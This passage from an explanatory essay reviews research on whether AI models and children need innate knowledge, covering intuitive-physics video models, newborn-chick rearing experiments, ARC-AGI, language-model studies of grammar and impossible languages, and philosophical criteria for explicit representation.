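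In December 2025, Su, LeGris and colleagues asked in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* whether models struggle with intuitive physics because their training videos differ from what infants see. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A pixel predictor trained on the same recordings scored 53%, a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%. The researchers conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for models to learn intuitive physics, and propose adding information about the child's own movements.

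This is weak evidence against learning from vision. All four models scored near chance, so the test was unlikely to reveal any benefit from child-like video. The experiment also included no data about movement, so the proposed remedy remains a guess. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees.

Aw and colleagues got much better results from similar recordings by changing the learning task. Their network receives one complete frame and only 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and is trained to predict the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second are useful mainly for working out what moved. After training, a researcher can find which pixels belong to a cup by shifting one patch of it in the input and checking which other pixels move with it in the prediction.

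A network trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children and another trained on 132 hours from a single child both came close to 100% in most categories of a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports objects. V-JEPA 2 also did so with its usual training data, but not when trained on the children's videos. The test is easy in some ways, because it shows the network where the hand ends up and passes any prediction that is closer to the real outcome than the original frame is. It also covers only a fraction of a second and doesn't test object permanence.

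Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". The network did substantially worse when 90% of both frames, or 45% of both, was hidden, so the engineers' choice, before training, of how much of each frame to hide was important. The procedures for extracting objects and motion from the network's predictions are also innate. The researchers suggest that evolution could supply such procedures because they are short enough to fit within the genome's limited capacity. The network's representations of cups and hands still come from the videos.

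### Does prediction error measure surprise?

Three papers from late 2026 question whether V-JEPA's scores mean what they seem to. Prediction error, like infants' looking times, can increase for reasons unrelated to whether an event is impossible.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. On average, V-JEPA 2's prediction error depended on whether the ball stopped or kept falling, not on whether that was physically possible.

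| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| **Opening** | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The network would have seemed to understand support if researchers had tested only the opening, but not if they had tested only the platform. Hristov and colleagues also trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations for IntPhys 2, and it distinguished possible from impossible videos 58% of the time. The activations may contain more information than a linear probe can extract. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on the same collection of videos, while a probe that could combine information across time scored 78%.

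Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the extra error occurs where the impossible event does. They marked the relevant part of each video and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For a V-JEPA network partway through training on children's videos, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network passed when error was measured over the whole picture but failed when it was measured in the relevant part, so it got the right answer, apparently for the wrong reason. In the other 24, averaging over the whole picture hid a correct response in the relevant part.

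Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran the most direct test of object permanence in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and had it predict the representation of the hidden region. They compared the prediction with the representations of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. In the first instant, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer to the empty scene every time. Yet this network scored 84.2% on IntPhys. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the prediction stayed closer to the scene with the ball for 1.1 seconds in one of the three network sizes.

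After a short course of extra training on balls in boxes, the network's predictions favoured the ball being inside a closed box in all cases, up from 5%. Its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But extra training without any boxes also raised the score, so a higher score doesn't show that a network has learned that boxes keep their contents.

These findings undermine the claim that the original V-JEPA study demonstrated an understanding of object permanence, but they don't show that permanence is impossible to learn from video. When Xie and Alanwar continued V-JEPA 2's training on video of people and robots handling objects, or on internet-style clips, its predictions retained a hidden moving object for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. This limited ability is much less than core knowledge, but the model learned it without a hand-written rule about objects. The result depended on which parts of the video the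 researchers hid during training.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Networks are hard to compare with children because nobody knows exactly what a child has seen. Experimenters can avoid this problem with newborn chicks by hatching them in darkness and controlling everything they see afterwards. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and try to stay near it.

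In an experiment by Justin Wood, each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chick saw this object on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other. The familiar object often appeared from a new angle, which could change the image more than replacing the object did. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks chose the familiar object 79% of the time when they saw it from the familiar angle and 69% of the time when they saw it from new ones.

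Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave vision transformers the same upbringing. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it, and recorded 80,000 images at ten per second, or a little over two hours of vision. The networks learned from these images without any labels. For each frame t, training reduced

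loss = −log[(e^(s(t,t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t,t+2)/τ)) / Σ e^(s(t,k)/τ)],

where s(t,k) is the similarity between the network's representations of frames t and k, the sum runs over all the other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. For example, suppose there are four other frames. If all are equally similar to frame t, the next two make up half the sum and the loss is 0.69. If the next two have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the loss falls to 0.13. The rule therefore pulls together whatever the virtual chick saw within about 0.3 seconds and pushes the rest apart.

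To test the networks, the researchers froze them and trained a linear classifier on their activations to tell the two objects apart. The networks matched or outperformed the chicks when the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 viewing ranges and tested on the remaining one. They still matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one range. Untrained networks did worst, and performance improved with the number of training images.

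A learning rule that uses time as its signal can thus produce features that carry over to new viewpoints, even from a single object and without any built-in concept of an object. The rule does have a built-in assumption that what was in view a moment ago is probably still in view. This is true of nearly everything an animal looks at, so the assumption is closer to the empiricist's general mechanisms than to core knowledge. Other signals also work. Lee and colleagues had earlier matched the chicks' performance with convolutional networks that learned from cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of single images. When the learning rule was the same, convolutional networks had a 7.3% advantage over the transformers.

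The comparison is not equal, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled pictures of both objects, whereas a chick gets no labels and sees the second object only in the test. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which scored above chance. The networks also went through their images 100 times, but chicks get plenty of data too. If a chick's brain takes in ten images a second, as Lee and colleagues assume for a rough comparison, it receives 36,000 in its first hour.

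### What a hatchling already has

The networks in these experiments have no built-in preference for either object, whereas a chick has an innate urge to approach the familiar one. Without that urge, there would be no behaviour to measure. A chick also hatches with a visual system arranged in stages that preserve the layout of the image, much as convolutional networks do.

Chicks may start with object permanence too. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks with a virtual object that was never hidden. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the screen hiding it during the first minute. Seven also succeeded when a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away out of sight.

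In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world that broke the rule, where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. A learner that learned only from the statistics of its surroundings should have searched behind the other screen.

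Eight chicks is a small sample, although the first experiment included over 700 trials per chick. A simpler explanation for the second experiment is that chicks go to where they last saw the object, whatever they expect to find there. This wouldn't easily explain the moving-screen trials, since the chicks had last seen the object in the middle of the room. Experience does play some part, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place are worse at finding hidden ones.

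If chicks hatch with object permanence, it needn't be written directly in their genes. Before hatching, waves of activity sweep across the retina, each a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that the brain trains itself on these waves by strengthening connections between neurons that fire in close succession. Permanence would then be innate in the sense that the chick has it before seeing anything, even though it was learned from activity in the egg. An engineer could copy this by training a network on artificial waves before showing it any video.

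### Puzzles that presuppose only core knowledge

The third kind of evidence comes from a test that assumes core knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of general intelligence is fair to people and machines only if its tasks assume no knowledge beyond what is innate in people. He listed four systems of innate knowledge, covering objects and simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary arithmetic, and basic geometry. He also recommended that engineers hard-code this knowledge into AI systems.

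The resulting puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a typical puzzle, a red square might slide right until it meets a grey wall. People can see the rule without schooling, but it is hard to see without treating the square as an object and the wall as solid.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. Leading AI models, which already did well on ARC-AGI-1, scored below 1% when the games came out. Their scores rose steeply in the following months.

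These are general-purpose models trained largely on what people have written and made, so their success suggests that hard-coding the four systems, as Chollet advised, is unnecessary for passing his kind of test. Their success is much weaker evidence about where the priors come from. Human text is full of accounts of things falling, blocking, containing and chasing each other, and the people who wrote it had whatever core knowledge humans have. Descriptions and solutions of earlier ARC puzzles are also on the internet. A model could learn the priors from all this even if no learner could acquire them from raw experience.

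Chollet limited the knowledge needed to solve his puzzles, but he couldn't control what a solver already knows. A high score is therefore equally compatible with the view that people are born with core knowledge, which models copy from them, and the view that anyone can learn it by watching. To distinguish between these views, researchers would have to give the puzzles to a system that had learned about objects without human descriptions, such as a network trained only on video from a child's head camera.

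## Does learning a language require innate knowledge of grammar?

Researchers can estimate how many words a child has heard and train a language model on the same number, which makes grammar one of the fairer areas for comparing children with machines. Chomsky's modern case for nativism also began with grammar.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

English speakers turn "The man will leave" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. (Auxiliaries are helping verbs like "will", "is" and "can".) A child who hears many questions like "Will the man leave?" could infer either of two rules:

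- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules produce different questions only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The man who is smoking will leave". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the man who is smoking leave?", while the linear rule gives "Is the man who smoking will leave?"

Sentences that would show a child which rule is right are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate of less than 0.1% of the sentences that adults say to children, and found 0.22% in their own collection. Yet children follow the hierarchical rule fairly consistently from about the age of four and a half. The argument from this to innate grammar has five steps:

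1. A learner has to pick the correct rule from many candidates.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and noisy, and leaves most of the wrong candidates standing.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with no assumptions about language could do this.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because failing to see how a general learner could succeed doesn't prove that none could. A general learner that found the right rules from a child's input would refute the argument. Large language models look like good candidates, since nobody programs grammar into them. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 chose the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time in every category of their test. But large models train on trillions of words, whereas estimates of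 what a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. Their success is therefore compatible with step 2, because that much language may provide enough evidence even if a child's input doesn't.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, entrants train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller division. The 2026 edition adds a division for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The models are usually tested on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, like those McCoy and Griffiths used.

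Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the first three contests and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. They conclude that models trained on child-sized collections of text generally fall short of people, and that making the text more like what children hear has mixed effects. Putting simple sentences before complicated ones, roughly as children encounter them, didn't consistently help either.

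The models fell short despite some advantages over children. Most went through their training text 3 to 10 times, and ten passes through 100 million words is a billion words of practice. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating the two as equivalent. The text was also often unlike what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the text used by the second contest's winner, and the winner of the third contest's 10-million-word division used none. Minimal pairs may also be too easy a test, since people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version next to it.

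### Four rules in one test

Most earlier studies used either 10 million words or fewer, or about 100 million. Yang and colleagues filled in the range between, which covers roughly the ages of three to five, when children learn the rules in question. Their training text was about three-quarters transcribed speech. They tested four rules that linguists commonly cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments:

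| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the girl who is singing stay? | Is the girl who singing can stay? |
| Islands (phrases that a question word can't come out of) | Who did he call after meeting Ann? | Who did he call Ann after meeting? |
| Binding (what "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
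| "Wanna" | When do you wanna sing? | Who do you wanna sing? |

The researchers removed every sentence that gave direct evidence for these rules from the 10-, 30- and 50-million-word collections, then trained transformers from random weights. For comparison, they trained a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M (nothing removed) | Four-word model, 50M |
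|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% | 61% |
| Binding | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 75% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four rules with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. They take this as a challenge to the claim that only innate syntax could produce such generalisation. Their case is good for islands and, with more data, for binding, where the four-word model did worse than chance. It is poor for question formation, the best-known example, because the transformers did not improve with more text and the four-word model, which can't keep track of a long clause, scored slightly higher. Scores a few points above 50% may reflect only which words tend to occur together. Even GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached only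 79%.

Direct evidence made little difference. The transformers trained on 50 million words averaged 69% without it and 67% with it. Whatever they learned about these rules came mostly from other sentences, so counting only the decisive examples children hear underestimates how much information they get.

Children improve much faster than the models. In earlier experiments, their accuracy on binding rose from about 58% at four to 89% at six, and on one kind of island from 55% to 93% within about a year. On question formation it rose from 38% to 80% between the ages of three and six. Yang and colleagues point out that these figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, so 38% on question formation doesn't mean they did worse than chance. But the difference in the rate of improvement is large, and on binding the transformers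 were still well below a six-year-old after 100 million words.

### Did built-in biases close the gap?

If children learn faster because they start with the right bias, a network with that bias should catch up. Yang and colleagues tried three candidates on 10 million words:

- Practice on strings of matching brackets before any English, to encourage a preference for nested structure.
- Training that pushes the network to attend to words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical tree, which a separate program supplies.
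- A memory limit that fades with training. It subtracts d × 0.6ᵗ from the attention score of a word d places back, where t counts passes through the text. After ten passes, the penalty has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size.

Training with grammatical trees gave the best results on three broad tests of grammar, and the memory limit gave the second best. The gains were smaller and less consistent on the four poverty-of-the-stimulus rules. The trees helped with binding and question formation, and brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

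This is awkward for a simple nativist account, because the network with trees received the structure of every training sentence, which is more help than any nativist thinks children get. But it is only weak evidence against innate grammar, because each bias had only one implementation, and nobody may have tried the right one yet.

A network might also learn a preference for hierarchical rules from one language and bring it to a second, where the preference would be innate with respect to that second language. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement. In "The dogs near the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", and not with the nearest noun, "donkey". The researchers first trained networks on English, German, Russian or Japanese text. For some networks, half of this text consisted of sentences supporting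 hierarchical rules. For the others, the researchers removed all such sentences. All the networks then trained on English text that fitted both the hierarchical rule and the nearest-noun rule.

Hierarchical evidence in the first language raised accuracy on artificial English test sentences by 5.5 percentage points when that language was also English, 1.7 when it was German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. On a smaller set of natural sentences, the German evidence seemed to lower accuracy. The researchers then gave every word fragment in the second stage a new code, so that the network couldn't recognise any from the first stage. The gain fell to 0.8 points even when both languages were English. Keeping the original codes for 1,000 fragments was enough to restore the gain.

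These networks seem to have learned a rule tied to particular words more than a general expectation that languages are hierarchical. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that their study has no implications for the original debate about children, but it does suggest that a small network doesn't easily pick up an abstract bias towards hierarchy from one language.

### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky has a separate objection to using language models as evidence about people. If children have innate grammar, there should be languages they can't learn. He and his colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models learn these "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, which would mean the models lack whatever makes human languages the way they are.

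Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering the English text from BabyLM. Here is what some of their alterations do to "She walks the old dog every morning":

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence |
| Fixed shuffle (one scramble for each sentence length) | dog She every the morning walks old |
| Local shuffle, in groups of three | the She walks every old dog morning |
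| Even and odd positions separated | She the dog morning walks old every |
| Full reversal | morning every dog old the walks She |
| Counting rule (verb ending four words late) | She walk the old dog every -s morning |

They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each language, five per language, and measured perplexity as training went on. Perplexity is a sensible measure of bias for most of the alterations. A reversible scramble preserves all the information in the original sentence, so a perfect predictor that knew the rule would have the same perplexity on both versions, and any gap comes from the learner. The random shuffle is an exception because it adds as much as log₂(7!), or about 12, bits of noise to a seven-word sentence, which makes it harder for every learner.

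The networks learned ordinary English most efficiently. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. The networks also learned the verb ending more readily when it came straight after the verb than four words later, though they did learn to handle this counting rule.

The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones based on grammatical structure. The objection applies well to the counting experiment, because "put the ending straight after the verb" is itself a linear rule, with a count of zero. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn rules more easily when the distances are short, but not that they learn hierarchical rules more easily than linear ones.

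### Do the results hold in other languages?

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. Within each language, the real version was almost always easier for the networks than its altered versions. The one exception was Italian with neighbouring words swapped, which was about as easy as real Italian. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in groups of three, so difficulty did not reliably separate real languages from altered ones across languages. A classifier that used perplexity to distinguish real languages from impossible ones scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

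This comparison is a strict test because languages differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to whether a child could learn them. A network could have every human bias and still learn Arabic less easily than slightly scrambled English.

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Perplexity was no higher for these than for orders that do occur. But when the trained networks had to choose between natural and rearranged sentences, those trained on the nonexistent orders generalised worse.

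Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a more negative result even when comparing each language with altered versions of itself. They applied six alterations to nine languages, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in only 28, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). In some cases, including fully reversed English, the impossible version was easier.

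Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, whereas full reversal and swapping the first and third words each did so in only two. Reversal keeps neighbours together, and swapping the first and third words leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so a learner that relies mainly on which words are close together would learn both easily. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that, across the wider literature, the hardest impossible languages are those that disturb local statistics. This points to a bias called information locality, an expectation that words which help to predict each other will be close together.

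Technical choices may also explain some of the disagreement. Ziv and colleagues split text into whole words, used Wikipedia and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini and colleagues had used. They argue that a real preference shouldn't disappear because of such details. That is reasonable, but it also means that neither set of learning curves is strong evidence on its own.

A model's size may also matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that models with billions of weights did about equally well on possible and impossible languages, while smaller models did much worse on the impossible ones. The larger models had already trained on ordinary text and received only extra training on the altered languages, so the result shows how flexible a large trained model is but doesn't reveal what biases it had before training.

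### Do impossible languages falsify language models?

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that these experiments rule out language models as models of human language, because networks learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell argue that the languages networks struggled with would be hard for any learner, since they were either random or, in the case of the fixed shuffles, amounted to a different random language for each sentence length. They regard these failures as uninformative because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner has to do badly at something. They add that models need far more data than children, and that distilling a prior for simple languages into a network didn't change this much.

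They are right about the random shuffle. Their use of the theorem is less convincing, because the theorem implies only that a learner will do badly on some problems, without identifying which ones. It is therefore informative if networks have trouble with the same languages that people would.

The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, whose article Bowers and Mitchell were criticising, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). They say that in the 2024 experiments, which they also co-authored, every impossible variant was harder to learn than English, though some only slightly. More importantly, they reject the assumption that a model must fail to learn impossible languages to be informative about people. They cite a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and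 accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same study to support the opposite view, because different brain regions handled the real and impossible rules. Either way, being able to learn an impossible language in a laboratory doesn't distinguish machines from people.

Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the innate biases a language learner needs can be softer and more general than linguists had assumed. They don't claim that language models refute innateness. In the traditional picture, a universal grammar rules some languages out completely, and its rules concern only language. In a neural network, the biases that help with language are soft, meaning they make some languages easier to learn without forbidding the rest, and many of them are useful for other tasks too. Their main example of such a bias is information locality.

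This seems a fair conclusion about what is possible, but there is still little evidence that networks share people's biases. Locality explains why a network has trouble learning a language in which neighbouring words are scrambled, but not why children prefer the main auxiliary to the first one, since the main auxiliary is often farther away. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, more modestly propose changing networks until they better separate possible from impossible languages, then studying which changes helped. For example, limiting most language models' nearly perfect memory for the text in front of them might bring them closer to people.

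### What a machine needs and what a child has

A machine doesn't need innate grammar to learn a language, provided it has enough text. Current language models start with random weights and a general-purpose architecture, and they learn to write grammatical English. It is still an open question whether a machine could do this without innate grammar from only as many words as a child hears. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained had partial success on islands and binding, but almost none on question formation.

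The debate about children is now over how they learn rules like binding so quickly, from tens of millions of words. It is no longer plausible that only a learner with built-in grammar could acquire such rules at all. Innate grammar is one possible explanation among several for children's speed. Children may have a more efficient general way of learning, or they may get more from their input than a transcript contains, since they hear tone of voice, take part in conversations and usually know what people are talking about. Sight can't be essential, because blind children learn to speak too.

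Experiments with networks can't easily decide between these explanations. If every network trained on a child's input fails, a different general learner might still succeed. If one does succeed, that will show that children could manage without innate grammar, but they might still have it, because evolution sometimes builds in what an animal might have learned, such as the design of a deer mouse's burrow.

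## When does a system represent something explicitly?

Both innate and learned knowledge can be explicit or implicit. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists define "explicit" differently, so a state that is explicit under one definition may not be under another.

Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom, and flipping either one toggles the light. The light is off when both switches are down, so it is on exactly when one is up and the other is down. A computer records the switch positions in two memory units, a and b, with 0 for down and 1 for up. Does the computer explicitly represent whether the light is on?

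### Dennett's explicit, implicit and tacit

In 1982 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation, as Spitzer (2016) describes in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A system represents something explicitly if it physically stores a representation that it can interpret and use. It represents something implicitly if the thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion. A pocket calculator tacitly represents the rules built into its circuits. If it instead looked up its answers in a stored table, it would represent those sums explicitly.

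On this account, the staircase computer explicitly represents the two switch positions. If it also stores the rule that the light is on when the positions differ, it implicitly represents whether the light is on. If it does not store the rule but has a circuit that starts a timer whenever the positions differ, it represents the rule tacitly.

The weakness of Dennett's definition of "implicit" is that it includes everything the stored information logically implies, however hard that is to derive. By this definition, a program that stores the rules of chess also implicitly represents whether White can force a win, although nobody has worked this out.

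Philosophers also disagree about whether tacit knowledge is representation at all. Andy Clark wrote that a female cricket finds a singing male without "anything really worth calling internal representations", because her body is built to turn towards the right song. Spitzer replies that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate. Spitzer relies on Fred Dretske's view that a representation must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. She argues that a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and that engineers designed them for that purpose.

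This works if "information" has its everyday meaning, as Spitzer intends. On a stricter reading, a state carries information about something only if that thing reliably causes the state, and a calculator's wiring is the same whatever numbers someone types in. On either reading, a researcher who records only what changes from one input to the next won't find tacit knowledge.

### Kirsh's constant-time criterion

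Jerry Fodor held that explicit information is encoded in the structure of a symbol, much as a written sentence encodes a fact. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, thought the comparison with writing was misleading. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh argued that written words seem explicit for four reasons: they have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is definite, and anyone who knows the language can grasp it directly. Kirsh thought the last reason mattered most, and that explicitness depends mainly on how quickly a system can use information.

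David Kirsh proposed that information is explicit if the system can retrieve it in constant time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the amount of material involved. The numeral 5 gives the number five explicitly. "The fifth root of 3125" gives it less explicitly, because most readers would have to calculate it. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the answer, so explicitness depends partly on the reader.

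Suppose a light in a tall building has a switch on every floor, and flipping any switch turns it on or off. The light is on when an odd number of switches are up. A computer that checks the switches one by one needs 8 steps for 8 floors and 80 steps for 80 floors. If it also has a unit that changes value whenever someone flips a switch, it can read the state of the light from that unit in one step, however many floors there are. By Kirsh's criterion, the unit makes the state of the light explicit.

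The fixed-time criterion gives no clear answer for a building with only two switches, because even a roundabout method takes a fixed time. The same problem arises for a neural network with a fixed number of layers. It takes the same number of steps for every picture, so the criterion, taken literally, would count everything the network can work out from a picture as explicit in the pixels.

In 1995 Robert Hadley objected that the criterion is too strict. It would exclude almost every sentence of ordinary language, presumably because longer sentences take longer to understand, yet a plain sentence is what most people think of as explicit. He also denied that people use the word in as confused a way as Kirsh had claimed. Kirsh later gave an example that partly answers the objection about sentences. "Police police police police police" is grammatical (police whom other police supervise also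 supervise police), but few readers understand it at once, so putting something into words doesn't guarantee that it is explicit.

Steiner objects that Kirsh and his followers confuse what a system can easily access with what is present in it. On their view, knowledge stored in a network's weights would be explicit if it is easy to use, even while the network isn't using it. The results of early visual processing would not be explicit if the rest of the mind can't access them, even though they exist and have effects.

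Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose function at that moment is to carry the content. The structure may extend over many neurons and share some of them with other structures, but it can't coincide completely with another. Weights usually fail this test because the same weights store many things at once. The staircase computer also fails unless it has a separate state for "on". *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the two, requiring a certain structure but also allowing degrees of explicitness.

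### Which parts of a fact are explicit?

The psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, start from ordinary speech. Someone who calls a man a bachelor implicitly conveys that he is unmarried. Similarly, they argue, a mind represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. Anything else that must be true for the mind to know the fact is implicit.

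Knowing that "this is a cat" involves a property (being a cat), an individual (this animal), a connection between them, and the assumption that the connection holds now. In a game where players call out the name of whatever animal appears, a player who calls "cat" makes only the property explicit. The listeners know from the rules of the game which animal the player means, and at what time.

Dienes and Perner argue that these parts can become explicit only in roughly this order, since nobody can represent that a particular animal is a cat without representing the property of being a cat. They use the idea to explain subliminal perception. If the word "butter" flashes too briefly for people to notice, they become more likely to mention butter when naming milk products, but they can't say which word flashed. Dienes and Perner suggest that these people represent the word without representing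 that it appeared.

Suppose the staircase computer has a unit that is 1 when the light is on. The unit makes "on" explicit but leaves implicit which light is on, and when. Both depend on the unit's connections to the switches and the rest of the computer. The same is true of the "cat" output of an image network.

On this account, a system can represent one part of a fact explicitly and leave another part implicit. But Steiner points out that the account doesn't settle whether the indicating state may be spread over many units or overlap with other states, and that a network's weights might also count as such a state.

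### What the next neuron can read

Neuroscientists often use the same measurable criterion as neural network researchers, counting information as explicit if a weighted sum of the system's activity (a linear readout) recovers it. For a yes/no property, the sum has to be above a threshold when the property is present and below it otherwise. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) justifies this criterion for brains on the grounds that a single neuron that receives enough of the activity could read the information by itself.

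An object's identity at the retina is the standard example of information that is present but not explicit. The retina's signals must contain enough information to distinguish cats from dogs, because the rest of the visual system has no other source. But a cat can be black or white, near or far, left or right, so a bright signal from one point on the retina is little evidence of a cat. The patterns that cats and dogs produce are so intermingled that no weighted sum of the signals separates them.

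Later stages of the visual system disentangle the patterns. In the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys and other primates, for example, a linear readout of neural activity can recover what kind of object the animal is seeing (Baker, Lange and colleagues, *Use and usability*, 2026).

Even at the retina, a linear readout can distinguish one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, because any two different pictures produce different signals. With enough weights, it can memorize many particular pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore recommend training the readout on some cats and dogs and testing it on others.

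### The same information in two forms

The two switches can also stand for neighbouring light detectors in a miniature retina, with signals a and b. There is an edge between the detectors when the signals differ.

A linear threshold on a weighted sum of two bits, a and b, can't correctly classify all four cases by whether the bits match or differ. It can get at most three right. For example, the rule "the bits differ if a + b is more than 0.5" is wrong only when both bits are 1.

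Now suppose the computer has a third unit that holds the product ab, which is 1 only when both switches are up. An ordinary network unit can compute this by adding a and b, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. A weighted sum of the three units then gives the right answer every time:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
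| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

The three units together make the state of the light explicit by the linear criterion, although no single unit stands for it. The state of the light seems not to be explicit by Dienes and Perner's definition, because the new unit's function is to indicate that both switches are up, not that the light is on.

The third unit adds no information in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. If the four cases are equally likely, someone who hasn't seen the units has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light, and a and b remove all of it. Their mutual information with the light is therefore 1 bit, and adding ab doesn't change that. Processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. By this measure, the visual system could at best preserve what the retina already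 has. Mutual information therefore can't define explicitness, because it stays the same when ab is added, even though ab makes the answer easy to read.

### Why stop at one linear step?

The linear criterion is partly arbitrary. Baker and colleagues point out that it may be too strict for brains, because a single neuron can do more than add up its inputs. The criterion may also be too loose, because a neuron is connected to relatively few others, while a researcher's readout can use every neuron in the recording.

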